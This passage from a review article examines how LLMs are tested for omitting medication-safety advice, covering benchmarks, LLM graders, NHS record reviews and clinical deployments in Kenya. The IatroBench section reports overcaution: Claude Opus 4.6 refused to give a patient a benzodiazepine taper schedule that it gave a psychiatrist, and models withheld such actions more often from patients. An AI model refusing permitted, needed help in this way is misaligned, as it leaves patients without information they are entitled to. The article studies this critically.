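More than 80% of the severe errors across all the models were omissions. This figure covers every kind of missing action, including tests, referrals and follow-up appointments, so it doesn't measure how often models miss a patient's medicines. Wu and colleagues say many of the omissions involved counseling and follow-up, and they don't report a separate figure for drug interactions. The percentage is also a share of severe errors, not of answers. If a system made one severe error in 5% of cases and 80% of those errors were omissions,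 4% of its answers would contain a severe omission.

The grading may also inflate the number of omissions. Two of Google's Gemini models compare each answer with the rubric, and they often mark an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it. For example, a doctor who reads "manage his warfarin as usual during the antibiotic" might order an extra INR test, but the models would probably mark that test as missing.

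The automated grader is reliable by the usual measure, agreement with physicians. Three physicians labeled 1,410 actions, and their agreement with the grader had a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78 among themselves. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The grader is therefore about as consistent as a physician at matching an answer to a list, but it can't detect actions missing from the list.

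Simple changes reduced some of the omissions. The general-purpose models scored higher when the prompt asked for complete recommendations, although the same prompt made the clinical tools slightly worse. Having a second model review the answer also helped if the final reviewer was strong. Answers reviewed by a different company's model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-reviewed answers. The paper doesn't show how much of either gain involved medicines.

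### Warnings that the doctor leaves out

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two with search engines and standard references but no AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied, and the same automated grader scored all 606 plans using the same rubrics.

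Doctors scored higher with access to AI than without it. Plans for which doctors used AI outscored the rest by a wider margin, but that comparison isn't randomized. Doctors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been different or had different cases. Doctors with AI still scored below the leading models working alone.

In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended an appropriate action that the doctor then left out of the plan. If the doctors had added everything it suggested to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's answers in those chats. Doctors sent an average of only 1.8 messages per chat, but those who sent more did no better.

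A model can give a correct warning that never reaches the patient. Bean and colleagues found a similar problem among members of the public.

The rubrics may have put the doctors at some disadvantage. The list of actions began with LLM suggestions, so a doctor's good idea that no model had proposed would receive no points. Doctors also do many things they don't write down, such as telling a patient when to call back, although the instructions asked for a full plan. The study measured written plans for cases on a screen, so it can't show whether AI access would have changed what happened to patients.

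### When a patient asks instead of a doctor

NOHARM's questions all come from doctors, and a patient who asks the same thing may get a different answer. Gringras (2026) tested this in *IatroBench* with 22 pairs of scenarios, one with a patient asking and the other with a doctor asking about essentially the same case.

In one pair, the patient has taken alprazolam (Xanax), a benzodiazepine used for anxiety, three times a day for three years. The psychiatrist who prescribed it has retired, the family doctor won't take over, and the patient has ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule to reduce the dose. In all five graded replies, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give one, although it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested places to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times.

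Omission harm runs from 0 (the reply gives the user a workable way forward) to 4 (the model doesn't engage at all). In the main analysis, five models averaged 1.38 in replies to patients and 1.00 in replies to doctors. Gringras left out a sixth model, GPT-5.2, because a third of its replies to doctors were empty. Nearly all of the empty replies had used up the output length limit, so they may reflect a technical problem rather than deliberate withholding.

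For drug interactions, it matters which information a model leaves out. Gringras listed six to eight critical actions for each scenario and marked those that a model's safety training might discourage, such as giving a patient a dose schedule. The models scored 68.9% on these actions with patients and 82.0% with doctors. On the other actions, such as confirming that sudden withdrawal is dangerous, they scored 71.2% with patients and 72.9% with doctors, a difference that could be due to chance.

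A warning about taking warfarin with levofloxacin belongs in the second group, because safety training is not an obvious reason for a model to withhold a warning about bleeding. So IatroBench is weak evidence that models would warn a doctor about an interaction but not a patient. But it shows that models leave out ordinary safety information whoever asks, since they lost more than a quarter of the available credit on these actions in both versions. These percentages come from eight of the 22 pairs.

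The scenarios can't show how common any of this is. Gringras designed them to put medical need in conflict with safety training, and kept only those that had triggered caution in at least four models during pilot runs. Besides who is asking, the two versions in every pair differ in wording and at least one clinical detail, and in 14 of the 22 pairs the reference answer is different too. One physician wrote all the reference answers, and no guideline supports the ten-day schedule for alprazolam in particular. The benchmark treats that schedule as an incomplete stopgap, and a reader who thinks a patient shouldn't reduce the drug without supervision could regard Opus's refusal as correct.

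### Two judges, two opinions

IatroBench also shows how much the count of omissions can depend on the scoring method. Gringras had two LLMs score the same 767 replies. The primary judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each reply an overall score for omission harm. The other, Claude Opus 4.6, carried out a "structured evaluation", first marking each critical action as present, partial or missing. The structured evaluation found at least some omission harm in 551 replies, but the primary judge gave 477 of these (86.6%) a score of zero.

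Gringras attributes this gap to a question in the primary judge's rubric. If a reply offers the user "at least one concrete, actionable path forward", its omission harm can't exceed 1. A refusal that sends the patient to an emergency department therefore scores no higher than 1, however much it leaves out. The same limit would apply to an answer that recommended levofloxacin to the man on warfarin without an INR test, because treating his pneumonia is a concrete path forward. Two physicians who applied the same rubric to 100 replies agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so replacing the LLM with a doctor wouldn't fix this. Gringras recommends dropping the question and scoring omissions against the checklist.

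This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A cap of 1 can lower a 2 or 3 to a 1, but it doesn't explain why the primary judge gave so many zeros. The choice of judge model also affects the scores. When Opus scored a sample of replies with the primary judge's rubric, it averaged 0.50 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash. The gap between the structured evaluation and the primary judge was 0.91 points, so roughly half of it may come from the models rather than the rubric, though the samples differed.

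It's also unclear which judge was right. Physicians never properly checked the structured evaluation, and only seven of the replies they scored also had a structured score. On those seven, the structured evaluation averaged 1.43, while the two physicians, using the rubric that Gringras criticizes, averaged 0.14 and 0.00. The 86.6% therefore measures how much the two scoring methods disagree. It would be the share of real harms the primary judge missed only if the structured evaluation were always correct.

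The disagreement changes the results for individual models. In the structured evaluation, where Opus scored its own replies, Opus had the largest gap between patients and doctors (0.65), and Meta's Llama 4 had a gap of 0.38. With the primary judge, Opus had almost no gap (0.06) and Llama 4 had the largest (0.83). The average gap was 0.22 with the primary judge, and 0.16 and 0.07 with two further judges. Those last two averages are too small to rule out a gap of zero.

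Judges are even less likely to agree when they have no checklist. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had several small models read answers to mental health questions and report any omissions that could harm the patient. The number of omissions reported depended heavily on which model was judging. The judges also sorted the advice into categories, such as whether it told the patient to seek care, and agreement was low even on this easier task (average kappa 0.118).

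High raw agreement can hide this problem. Two of those judges agreed on 97.6% of answers about whether the advice called for a test or a specialist, but their kappa was zero because both almost always answered no and they disagreed about the exceptions. Serious interactions are also rare, so two judges could agree on nearly every answer and still flag entirely different ones.

In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five LLMs score medical answers from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, and used the median of the five scores. Omissions have no separate category, and incomplete information counts as part of "informational" harm. The median keeps one or two unreliable judges from deciding the result, but it can also hide an omission that most judges miss. If two judges notice a missing warfarin warning and score the answer 0.8, while three miss it and score it 0.1, the median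 is 0.1, well below the 0.4 threshold for a critical answer. With a rubric item about the INR test, all five judges would have to answer the same specific question.

### Rubrics for individual cancer patients

A rubric can also be specific to one patient at one point in their care. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, used the records of 405 people with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. They wrote 17,688 criteria for 941 decision points, from the first tests to follow-up after treatment, and gave the models only the information available at each point. Cancer specialists designed templates for the criteria, a model helped fill in each patient's facts, and the specialists reviewed the results.

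Unlike NOHARM, this test gives every criterion the same weight. A met criterion earns one point, a partly met criterion earns half a point, an omission earns nothing, and an error loses half a point. So the first two answers about the man on warfarin would each score 75 out of 100, because missing an INR test lowers the score as much as missing an X-ray. Answer C would score 62.5 if the grader treated the wrong dosing interval as an error. Equal weights are easier to defend than weights of 1:8:24, but they can't distinguish a dangerous omission from a trivial one.

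The scoring separates omissions from errors, and the balance between them changes greatly over the course of care. The table shows the share of required decisions that the 30 models omitted or got wrong.

| Stage of care | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging (how far the cancer has spread) | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
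| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Staging requires a specific answer, so a model that doesn't know it will usually give a wrong one. A treatment plan has many parts, and a model can leave one out while the rest looks fine. The averages include many small models. In treatment, GPT-5.1 omitted 0.8% of the required decisions, while the small medical model HealthGPT-Pro-4B omitted 19.1%.

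A separate set of criteria measures whether the answer uses the relevant facts in the record, which roughly shows whether the model overlooked anything. For treatment, the models left out 25.7% of these facts. Some of the omitted facts may still have influenced the plan, since a model can account for poor kidney function without mentioning it.

The treatment criteria cover cancer stage, organ function, hearing, other illnesses and limits on treatment, but even here the published list of topics doesn't name current medicines or drug interactions. Cisplatin, a standard chemotherapy drug for this cancer, can damage the kidneys and hearing, and so can some antibiotics. The rubric would check whether the model considered the patient's kidneys and hearing, but an answer might lose no points for ignoring an antibiotic the patient is taking. An individual patient's criteria could still mention a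 drug as a limit on treatment.

The wording of the question affected how much the models left out. Zhang and colleagues asked each question in three ways, with the same record and rubric. Compared with a question that named the task, asking only for the patient's status and the next step lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models, typically by about 10 points. Listing what the answer should cover raised the quality in 28 models, but typically by only 2 points.

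The detailed question also made answers less faithful to the record in 28 models and worse at following safety limits in 19. In one example, the model said the patient had an inflamed esophagus, which nobody had confirmed, and recommended interrupting radiotherapy without first checking that the patient was still receiving it. So a doctor who adds "and check for interactions" may get a warning that the model would otherwise have left out, but may also get more unjustified warnings. This is a guess, because none of the three versions asked specifically about medicines.

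An LLM did the grading here too. Three clinicians checked its grading of 108 answers and agreed with 80.1% of its verdicts, while they agreed with one another 84.0% of the time. The LLM and the clinicians all did worst at judging whether the evidence was sufficient for a decision, where agreement was about 69%.

### Counting interactions directly

The most relevant scoring advice comes from research on patients with several long-term illnesses (multimorbidity), who usually take several drugs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind NOHARM, offers guidelines for testing LLMs that recommend treatment for these patients. It mainly argues that good numerical results can hide serious safety problems that only appear when experts read the recommendations closely. The guidelines therefore call for both numerical scoring and close expert review,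 with measures designed for multimorbidity.

The same researchers had tried such measures a year earlier. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, tested GPT-4o and three other models, all now old, on four difficult cases. Besides precision and recall, they compared each revised treatment plan with the original:

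- interaction ratio = interactions in the revised plan ÷ interactions in the original (lower is better)
- medication ratio = drugs in the revised plan ÷ drugs in the original (lower is better)
- goals ratio = share of treatment goals met by the revised plan ÷ share met by the original (higher is better)

A similar ratio covers drugs that are unsafe with one of the patient's illnesses. The best models' recommendations were correct and addressed all the treatment goals but were incomplete. Some models also added unnecessary drugs, which created new interactions. A team of LLMs playing different specialists did no better overall than a single LLM playing a general practitioner.

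One of the four cases shows why no single ratio is enough. A 67-year-old woman takes warfarin for an artificial heart valve, and her doctor prescribes sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim for a urinary infection. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect. Suppose the original plan contains only these two drugs, with one interaction, and meets two goals: preventing clots and clearing the infection. Three possible revisions would score as follows.

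| Revised plan | Interaction ratio | Medication ratio | Goals ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the warfarin, keep the antibiotic | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch to an antibiotic that doesn't interact | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep both, reduce the warfarin slightly, test the INR | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stopping the warfarin scores best on the first two ratios, although it could let a clot form on the valve and cause a stroke. Only the goals ratio reflects this problem. The ratios also count all interactions equally, so replacing a minor one with a life-threatening one would leave the score unchanged.

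The clinicians who wrote the case accept the third plan. They suggest cutting the warfarin dose by 10% to 20% and testing the INR from the third to fifth day of the antibiotic. Yet if every interacting pair counts, the plan's interaction ratio is 1, the same as for a model that missed the interaction and left the prescription unchanged. To distinguish the two answers, the rubric needs an item for the dose change and the INR test.

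## Medication reviews on real patient records

Physicians rewrote NOHARM's cases before giving them to any model. Real records are longer and less complete, and nobody has picked out the relevant facts. In a retrospective study, researchers run a model on real patients' records and have experts judge its advice, which the patients never receive.

The usual task is a medication review, in which a clinician goes through every medicine a patient takes and decides what to stop, start or change. As in the interaction tests, the researchers tell the model to look for problems, so the results don't show whether it would raise one without being asked.

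### 277 patients from Cheshire and Merseyside

The most detailed study of this kind is the NHS one by Normand and colleagues, who had access to the coded records of 2,125,549 adults in north-west England. These records include diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays, but not the free-text notes in which doctors explain their decisions.

A random sample would have contained few hazardous prescriptions, so the researchers drew three groups of 100 patients. The first group had matched at least one rule for hazardous prescribing, such as warfarin with an antibiotic. The second matched no rule but resembled the first in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their family doctor. The third came from the remaining patients who matched no rule, and included 50 whom the model had flagged and 50 whom it hadn't. The researchers then dropped 23 patients because of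 poor data, which left 277.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025, so the researchers could run it without sending records outside their secure system. It received each record in date order, with every prescription marked as active or past. It had one attempt, without reference sources, to list the problems, cite evidence for each and propose a plan.

One clinician with expertise in medication safety judged each answer on whether the model had found any problem, whether it had found the right ones, and whether its plan was appropriate. The researchers had tried to use codes in the patient records to determine the correct answers, but the codes barely predicted whether medicines would change. Within three months, 30.8% of medicines changed after reviews coded as finding a problem, compared with 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none.

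### From a flag to the right plan

| Result | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed a change (206 patients)** | | |
| Model flagged at least one problem | 206 | 100% |
| It also got all the problems right | 121 | 59% |
| It also proposed a fully correct plan | 71 | 34% |
| **Needed no change (71 patients)** | | |
| Model flagged nothing | 59 | 83% |

The model's answer was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including the 59 for whom the right answer was to do nothing. It was fully correct for only about a third of the patients who needed a change.

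The sensitivity of 100% means only that the model found some problem in every patient who had one. For 28 patients, everything it listed was right, but it missed something else the clinician found.

The prescribing rules give a better estimate of how often the model missed a particular hazard, because they identify the hazard without using the model's output. In 52 patients, the clinician agreed that a rule had identified a real hazard. The model flagged all 52 patients but named that hazard in only 43, so it missed the hazard in 17% of them. Its plan was right for 40 of the 43 patients whose hazard it named. Only one of the eight rules in this analysis, warfarin with an antibiotic, covers a pair of interacting drugs. The others cover drugs that are unsafe with a particular illness, missing blood tests, or missing protective medicines.

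The specificity of 83% depends heavily on how the researchers chose the patients. The model correctly flagged nothing for 59 patients, but 44 of them were in the sample because the model had flagged nothing. Among the patients the researchers chose without looking at the model's output, 22 needed no change, and the model flagged nothing for 15 of those (68%). These patients had more complicated records than most people. Normand and colleagues estimate a specificity of 92.3% for the general population, but they also found that the model flagged 46.3% of ordinary patients. At that rate, a practice with 10,000 adults would have about 4,600 flagged patients to check.

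### Right about the danger, wrong about the plan

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on too little information, or missed a specific danger | 51 (29%) | Advised stopping a specialist's drug without consulting the specialist |
| Applied a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 (28%) | Advised restarting four heart medicines in a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier |
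| Misunderstood how UK healthcare works | 30 (17%) | Mistook two tablet strengths for a duplicate |
| Got a fact wrong | 25 (14%) | Claimed that a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a heart drug, contained the blood thinner clopidogrel |
| Had the right goal but an unsafe way of reaching it | 23 (13%) | Advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

Normand and colleagues class 86% of the errors as failures of contextual reasoning and the other 25 as factual errors. Three of their cases show failures of contextual reasoning about patients' existing medicines.

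One patient was taking naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and methotrexate, an immune suppressant, for a rheumatic disease. Naproxen can slow the body's removal of methotrexate. The model identified the interaction and advised withholding the methotrexate. Withholding it could have brought back a serious illness, and only specialists start this drug, so the clinician wanted the rheumatologist consulted first. Replacing the naproxen might also have solved the problem.

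A 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, took warfarin and had recently started verapamil. She also had heart failure, which verapamil can make worse. The model advised stopping verapamil immediately. But she was probably taking it to slow her heart rate, and without a replacement, her heart could have started to race. The clinician recommended finding out why she was taking it, then considering safer alternatives and talking to a specialist.

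The third patient, a 56-year-old woman, had prescriptions for ramipril 2.5 mg and ramipril 1.25 mg. The model treated these as duplicates and advised stopping the 1.25 mg prescription. Her doctor intended a daily dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides, so the advice would have cut her dose by a third. The researchers had told the model in its prompt that such "duplicates" are common practice.

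In the first two answers, the model's mistake was to treat the existing medicine only as a hazard to remove. It identified the relevant drugs and correctly stated the danger, so none of the four failures behind a medication omission occurred. A test that counted only missed dangers would therefore mark both answers as successes.

The clinician also graded how much harm the patient would probably suffer if someone followed the advice without checking it. The clinician expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. The harm was potentially severe in one case, that of the woman on verapamil, and wasn't likely to be fatal in any. These percentages exactly fit a total of 147 grades (71, 64, 11 and 1) and can't be shares of the 178 failures, so the clinician may have given one grade per patient. In that case, the advice could have caused moderate or severe harm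 to 12 of the 277 patients, or about 4%.

That is fairly reassuring for a sample with so many difficult patients. But a scale based on following the model's advice is less suited to problems missing from that advice. Normand and colleagues also point out that adjusting long-term medicines may be less dangerous than prescribing in an emergency.

### Which medicines are current

A prescription record shows what a doctor ordered, not what the patient actually takes. Several of the NHS failures came from treating the record as a list of what the patient was swallowing:

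- An 84-year-old woman on warfarin was due to take the antibiotic flucloxacillin, and a note told her to stop simvastatin during the course. The model listed simvastatin as still active and advised stopping it immediately.
- A 95-year-old man had two ACE inhibitors on his list, ramipril and quinapril. The model warned that taking both could injure his kidneys, but a note explained that he was getting ramipril only until quinapril came back into stock.
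- A 30-year-old pregnant woman had two entries for the antidepressant venlafaxine. The model added them up to 525 mg a day and advised stopping both. In fact, one dose had replaced the other, and the record noted that she wasn't taking them together.
- A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her list, so the model advised starting it urgently. She must already have been using insulin, probably through a pump supplied by a hospital.

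In the first three cases, the model overlooked the explanation in the record. (The data had no free-text clinical notes, but some short remarks on prescriptions evidently survived.) The model counted a drug that the patient wasn't taking, whereas the usual error is to miss one that the patient takes. The result is a false alarm, or advice to stop a treatment that the patient needs.

The medication list for the woman with diabetes was incomplete. Her record didn't mention insulin, so the model treated her as though she wasn't using any. A doctor who followed the advice without asking her could have given her a second supply, and too much insulin can be fatal.

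The same gap can hide a real interaction. If a hospital supplies a patient's methotrexate and the family doctor's list doesn't include it, the antibiotic trimethoprim will look safe, although the two together can cause severe methotrexate poisoning. Missing methotrexate is also harder to notice than missing insulin in a patient with diabetes, because many patients with rheumatic disease take something else.

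Even a correct medication list rarely includes the reason for each drug. According to *RxReduce*, which describes an LLM system for finding stomach-acid drugs that hospital patients no longer need, these reasons are often in the notes or scattered through the chart, and a review often means scanning hundreds of pages. The NHS model had no such notes, so it could only infer why the 76-year-old woman took verapamil, though her atrial fibrillation was a strong clue.

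### Longer lists and repeated runs

The researchers combined the clinician's judgments into a score from 0 to 1, half for finding the right problems and half for the plan. The average score fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores were also lower for older patients and those with more long-term illnesses. These three measures rise together, and none had a clear effect of its own once the researchers accounted for the other two. Together they explained only 10% of the variation in scores, so patients on few medicines could still get a poor review.

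The drop may seem surprisingly small, since four medicines make 6 pairs and 15 make 105. The scoring hides part of the difficulty, because a model that finds at least one problem loses the same credit whether it misses one other or five. However, patients on few medicines more often have no problems, and a model earns a full point for correctly recommending no change. Some of the drop may therefore come from differences in how many patients had a problem.

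Normand and colleagues also ran the model ten times on the same records and used an LLM judge to score each answer against the clinician's findings. For a typical patient, the best and worst runs differed by about 0.55 on the same 0 to 1 scale. Answers were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients. The judge's scores varied much less when it rescored the same answer, so most of the variation came from the model. A doctor who runs such a review once may get a warning that another run would have left out.

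### Whether missing knowledge is a minor problem

Normand and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how models apply their knowledge, not how much they have. Some of their cases strongly support this. The model noticed that a 75-year-old woman on methotrexate lacked folic acid, which protects against side effects, but it missed the same omission in a man on weekly methotrexate injections. It also kept flagging duplicates after the researchers had explained them in the prompt.

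The ratio of six contextual failures to each factual one is less certain, because it depends on how the researchers classified the failures. They class the 30 misunderstandings of UK healthcare as contextual, yet attribute them to a gap in the model's basic knowledge. In one of these cases, the model recommended a 6 mg perindopril tablet, which doesn't exist. In four patients, the model failed to taper a drug that needed it, which could also reflect a lack of knowledge. Moving these 34 failures to the factual category would raise its share from 14% to 33% and reduce the ratio to two to one.

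Other cases also seem misclassified. The model warned that low-dose atorvastatin taken with amlodipine could cause muscle damage, but the clinician considered that interaction important only with simvastatin or high-dose atorvastatin. The researchers class this error as applying a safety threshold too rigidly, although misjudging how serious an interaction is would usually count as a knowledge gap.

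A bigger difficulty is that the clinician could see the model's answer while judging the patients. The clinician first looked at the record alone, but only to decide whether it contained enough information. Seeing the answer can pull a reviewer's judgment toward it, an effect called anchoring. Anchoring is particularly likely to hide gaps in the model's knowledge, because the answer leaves out any interaction missing from that knowledge, and the clinician has to notice it without help.

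The researchers tried to measure this effect. The clinician agreed with the model's basic verdict (problem or no problem) for 95.7% of patients. From the repeated runs, the researchers calculated that two runs would give the same verdict only 87.8% of the time. They treated the 7.9-point difference as the minimum effect of anchoring. But a model can be right more often than its runs match, so the difference could arise without anchoring. If the model were right 94% of the time and its errors were independent, two runs would match only about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²).

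The 59 patients whom the model didn't flag provide better evidence. The clinician agreed with the model on all of them, but the model would have flagged about 22 of them on another run. If none of those 22 had a problem, the new flags would be false alarms, and the model's usual specificity would be at most about 63%. If some did have a problem, both the model and the clinician missed it, so the true sensitivity was below 100%. Either way, at least one of the two headline results is too favorable.

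The prompt may also have caused some of the contextual failures. It required a plan that completely removed the danger, and it ruled out a referral that didn't state what needed to happen. One of its examples of a correct answer began "Stop verapamil immediately," and the model came close to copying it when it gave the same advice for the 76-year-old woman. Under the prompt's rules, keeping levofloxacin for the man on warfarin and testing his INR might not have counted as a solution, although the drug's label advises close monitoring. In 42 of the 178 failures, the model acted too soon, and a prompt that allowed "ask the rheumatologist first" might have prevented some of these. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that asking for decisive answers may have contributed to the overconfidence.

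Their comparison of models doesn't settle the question. On the automated score, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.459 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.334. The medical model MedGemma scored 0.239, only slightly above the 0.196 of the general model it is based on. The researchers take this as evidence that size and general reasoning matter more than medical training. But larger models usually know more facts as well as reason better. When the researchers had gpt-oss-120b reason for longer, its score fell slightly to 0.435, a difference that could be due to chance.

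The conclusion probably holds in a weaker form. This model could identify most of the common dangers in these records and often handled them badly, but the study can't show how many less familiar interactions it couldn't identify. It would have helped to run an interaction checker on the same 277 lists, have a pharmacist who hadn't seen the model's answers decide which alerts mattered, and count how many of those the model left out.

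### Comparisons with pharmacists and doctors

In a blinded comparison, the experts finish their review before anyone runs the model, so its output can't anchor their judgment. In *Conducting Medication Reviews*, Ten Hoope, Marongiu and colleagues (2026) used 51 reviews that a geriatric internist and a hospital pharmacist had already carried out for older patients. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, the patient data that the experts had used, plus guidelines on treating people who take many medicines. Two pharmacists then compared the results.

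The experts had proposed 183 changes and the model proposed 202, but agreement was only 27.7%. The model made 19 valid suggestions that the experts had missed and 84 incorrect ones, so a doctor who read only its new ideas would have to reject more than four for each useful one. The paper gives the incorrect suggestions as 33.7%, which implies a total of about 249, but 84 is 42% of the model's 202 suggestions.

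The model matched medicines to the right diagnoses 86.4% of the time, but chose suitable targets for lab results only 46.7% of the time. Suitable targets vary by patient, so a frail 90-year-old with diabetes may need a less strict blood sugar target than a healthy 60-year-old. The low score on targets fits the NHS finding that models apply general rules without adjusting them to the patient.

Two careful reviewers may choose different changes for the same patient, so the model wasn't necessarily wrong wherever it disagreed with the internist and pharmacist. It would help to know how often a second internist and pharmacist would have agreed with the first pair. The model's 27.7% agreement would look much less bad if the two pairs agreed on only half of the changes than if they agreed on 90%.

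Other comparisons also favor human experts, at least over older models. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues report that physicians outperformed ChatGPT at giving real-world advice on drug treatment. *DrugGPT*, a conference poster, compares a GPT-4-based model with hospital pharmacists on prescriptions for apixaban and related blood thinners. The model matched clinical practice better than earlier GPT versions. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), Ong, Jin and colleagues instead tested a model as an aid to experts.

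Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, tested GPT-4o separately on identifying relevant prescribing criteria and on applying them to patients. They used the records of 92 older emergency patients in the US, who took 626 oral medicines between them. GPT-4o first picked out the published criteria that might apply to each medicine, such as a warning about a certain drug in people with gout. It then read the patient's notes and test results and decided whether to recommend stopping the medicine. Medical students did the same, and emergency physicians settled the disagreements.

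GPT-4o was good at the first step, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 90%. At the second step, its precision fell to 47%, so more than half of its recommendations to stop a medicine were wrong. It recommended stopping 11.6% of the medicines, compared with 1.9% for the students. ChatGPT-5 also raised too many alerts in the intensive-care test by Ceylan and colleagues, but it lacked the patients' notes and test results, which GPT-4o had.

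In one case, GPT-4o advised stopping warfarin because the patient's INR was high. Warfarin is meant to raise the INR, and this patient's was at the intended level, but the model attributed it to a bleeding disorder. In another case, it treated a missing electrocardiogram as an abnormal one and advised stopping an antidepressant that can lengthen the QT interval, although the record contained no history of a long interval.

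Socrates and colleagues had the model assess one medicine at a time, because early tests with all the medicines and criteria together produced simple errors. This makes it harder for a model to skip a drug, though each list takes more runs to check. They also tested whether GPT-4o could identify its own doubtful answers for a doctor to review. Its confidence ratings helped little, because they never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong.

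The human standard in this study was also weak. When the two students independently judged the same 75 medicines, their agreement on which ones to stop was low (kappa 0.33). The two physicians agreed much more closely (kappa 0.75), but they reviewed only the cases in which GPT-4o and a student had disagreed, so they could not have caught a mistake that GPT-4o and the student had both made.

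## What has been observed in clinics and in tools already in use

The patients in the medication reviews never received the model's advice. Once a tool is in use, the outcome also depends on what the clinic's software sends to the model and what the clinician does with the answer. Much of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its two studies counted many kinds of errors and didn't report medication omissions separately.

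### A button in the patient's record

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, the company added an "AI Consult" button to its electronic records. Pressing it sent the data from the current visit to GPT-4o, which returned feedback in a text box. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026).

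The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major concern. Inappropriate medication was the most common problem, with 54 cases, and another six involved a wrong or unsafe dose. The clinician's final notes reflected some or all of the harmful output in 67 consultations.

The clinicians' own first drafts had more problems. The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of them (37%), and 272 of those involved an inappropriate medicine. The tool's advice removed a risk completely in 67 consultations and partly in 51, although the paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated. In another 362 consultations, the clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful advice, much as the US physicians in the NOHARM study left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4.

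Agweyu and colleagues worry that clinicians adopted 58% of the tool's harmful outputs but only 22% of its beneficial ones. Some of this gap may come from what counts as adopting advice. When the team re-examined the major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Clinicians can follow an endorsement by leaving their plan as it is, but they have to change the plan to follow a correction, and they made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of consultations.

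The tool could easily make a medication omission by endorsing a clinician's order. If a clinical officer ordered ibuprofen for the woman on apixaban, the tool might reply that ibuprofen is suitable for a sore knee. The reviewers would probably have classed that reply as inappropriate medication, the same category as drugs that were wrong for the illness. The main paper describes no case involving a medicine the patient already took, so the 54 cases may include several medication omissions or none.

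The model may also have lacked information about patients' existing medicines. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, list what the software sent from the current visit: age and sex, vital signs, free-text notes, chronic illnesses, pregnancy history, test results, the diagnosis and the medication orders. They don't mention a separate list of existing medicines. A medicine from another clinic would therefore have been included only if the clinician had typed it into the notes. The reviewers also worked from Penda's records, so they would have had trouble noticing that it was missing.

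Only 14 of the 1,469 patients were 60 or older, and 39% were under 18. None of the older patients received harmful advice in their consultations, but with so few patients, the true rate in this age group could be as high as 23%. The review is therefore weak evidence about people who take many medicines.

It also covers only the longest of the tool's answer formats. Obong'o and colleagues counted 75,519 requests made between February and October 2024. Of these, 15% were for this format and 61% were for a summary of at most one paragraph. The short summaries have less room for warnings, so they may have left out more of them. User feedback probably wouldn't reveal the missing warnings. Clinicians rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of their ratings were a thumbs-up.

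### The same tool running in the background

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a field such as the diagnosis or medications. The model checked the record so far and showed a green tick (no concern), a yellow bell (optional advice) or a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested this version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, although their paper came out before the review of the older one.

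Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study's headline count is 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool, and treatment errors 13% less common.

The published results imply that about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it had a treatment error. These rates are very high, partly because "treatment" includes referrals, patient education and follow-up as well as prescriptions. They also depend on the rater: two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only slightly better than chance on whether it had a treatment error (kappa 0.22). The comparison between the groups is more reliable than either rate, because the raters judged both groups by the same rules.

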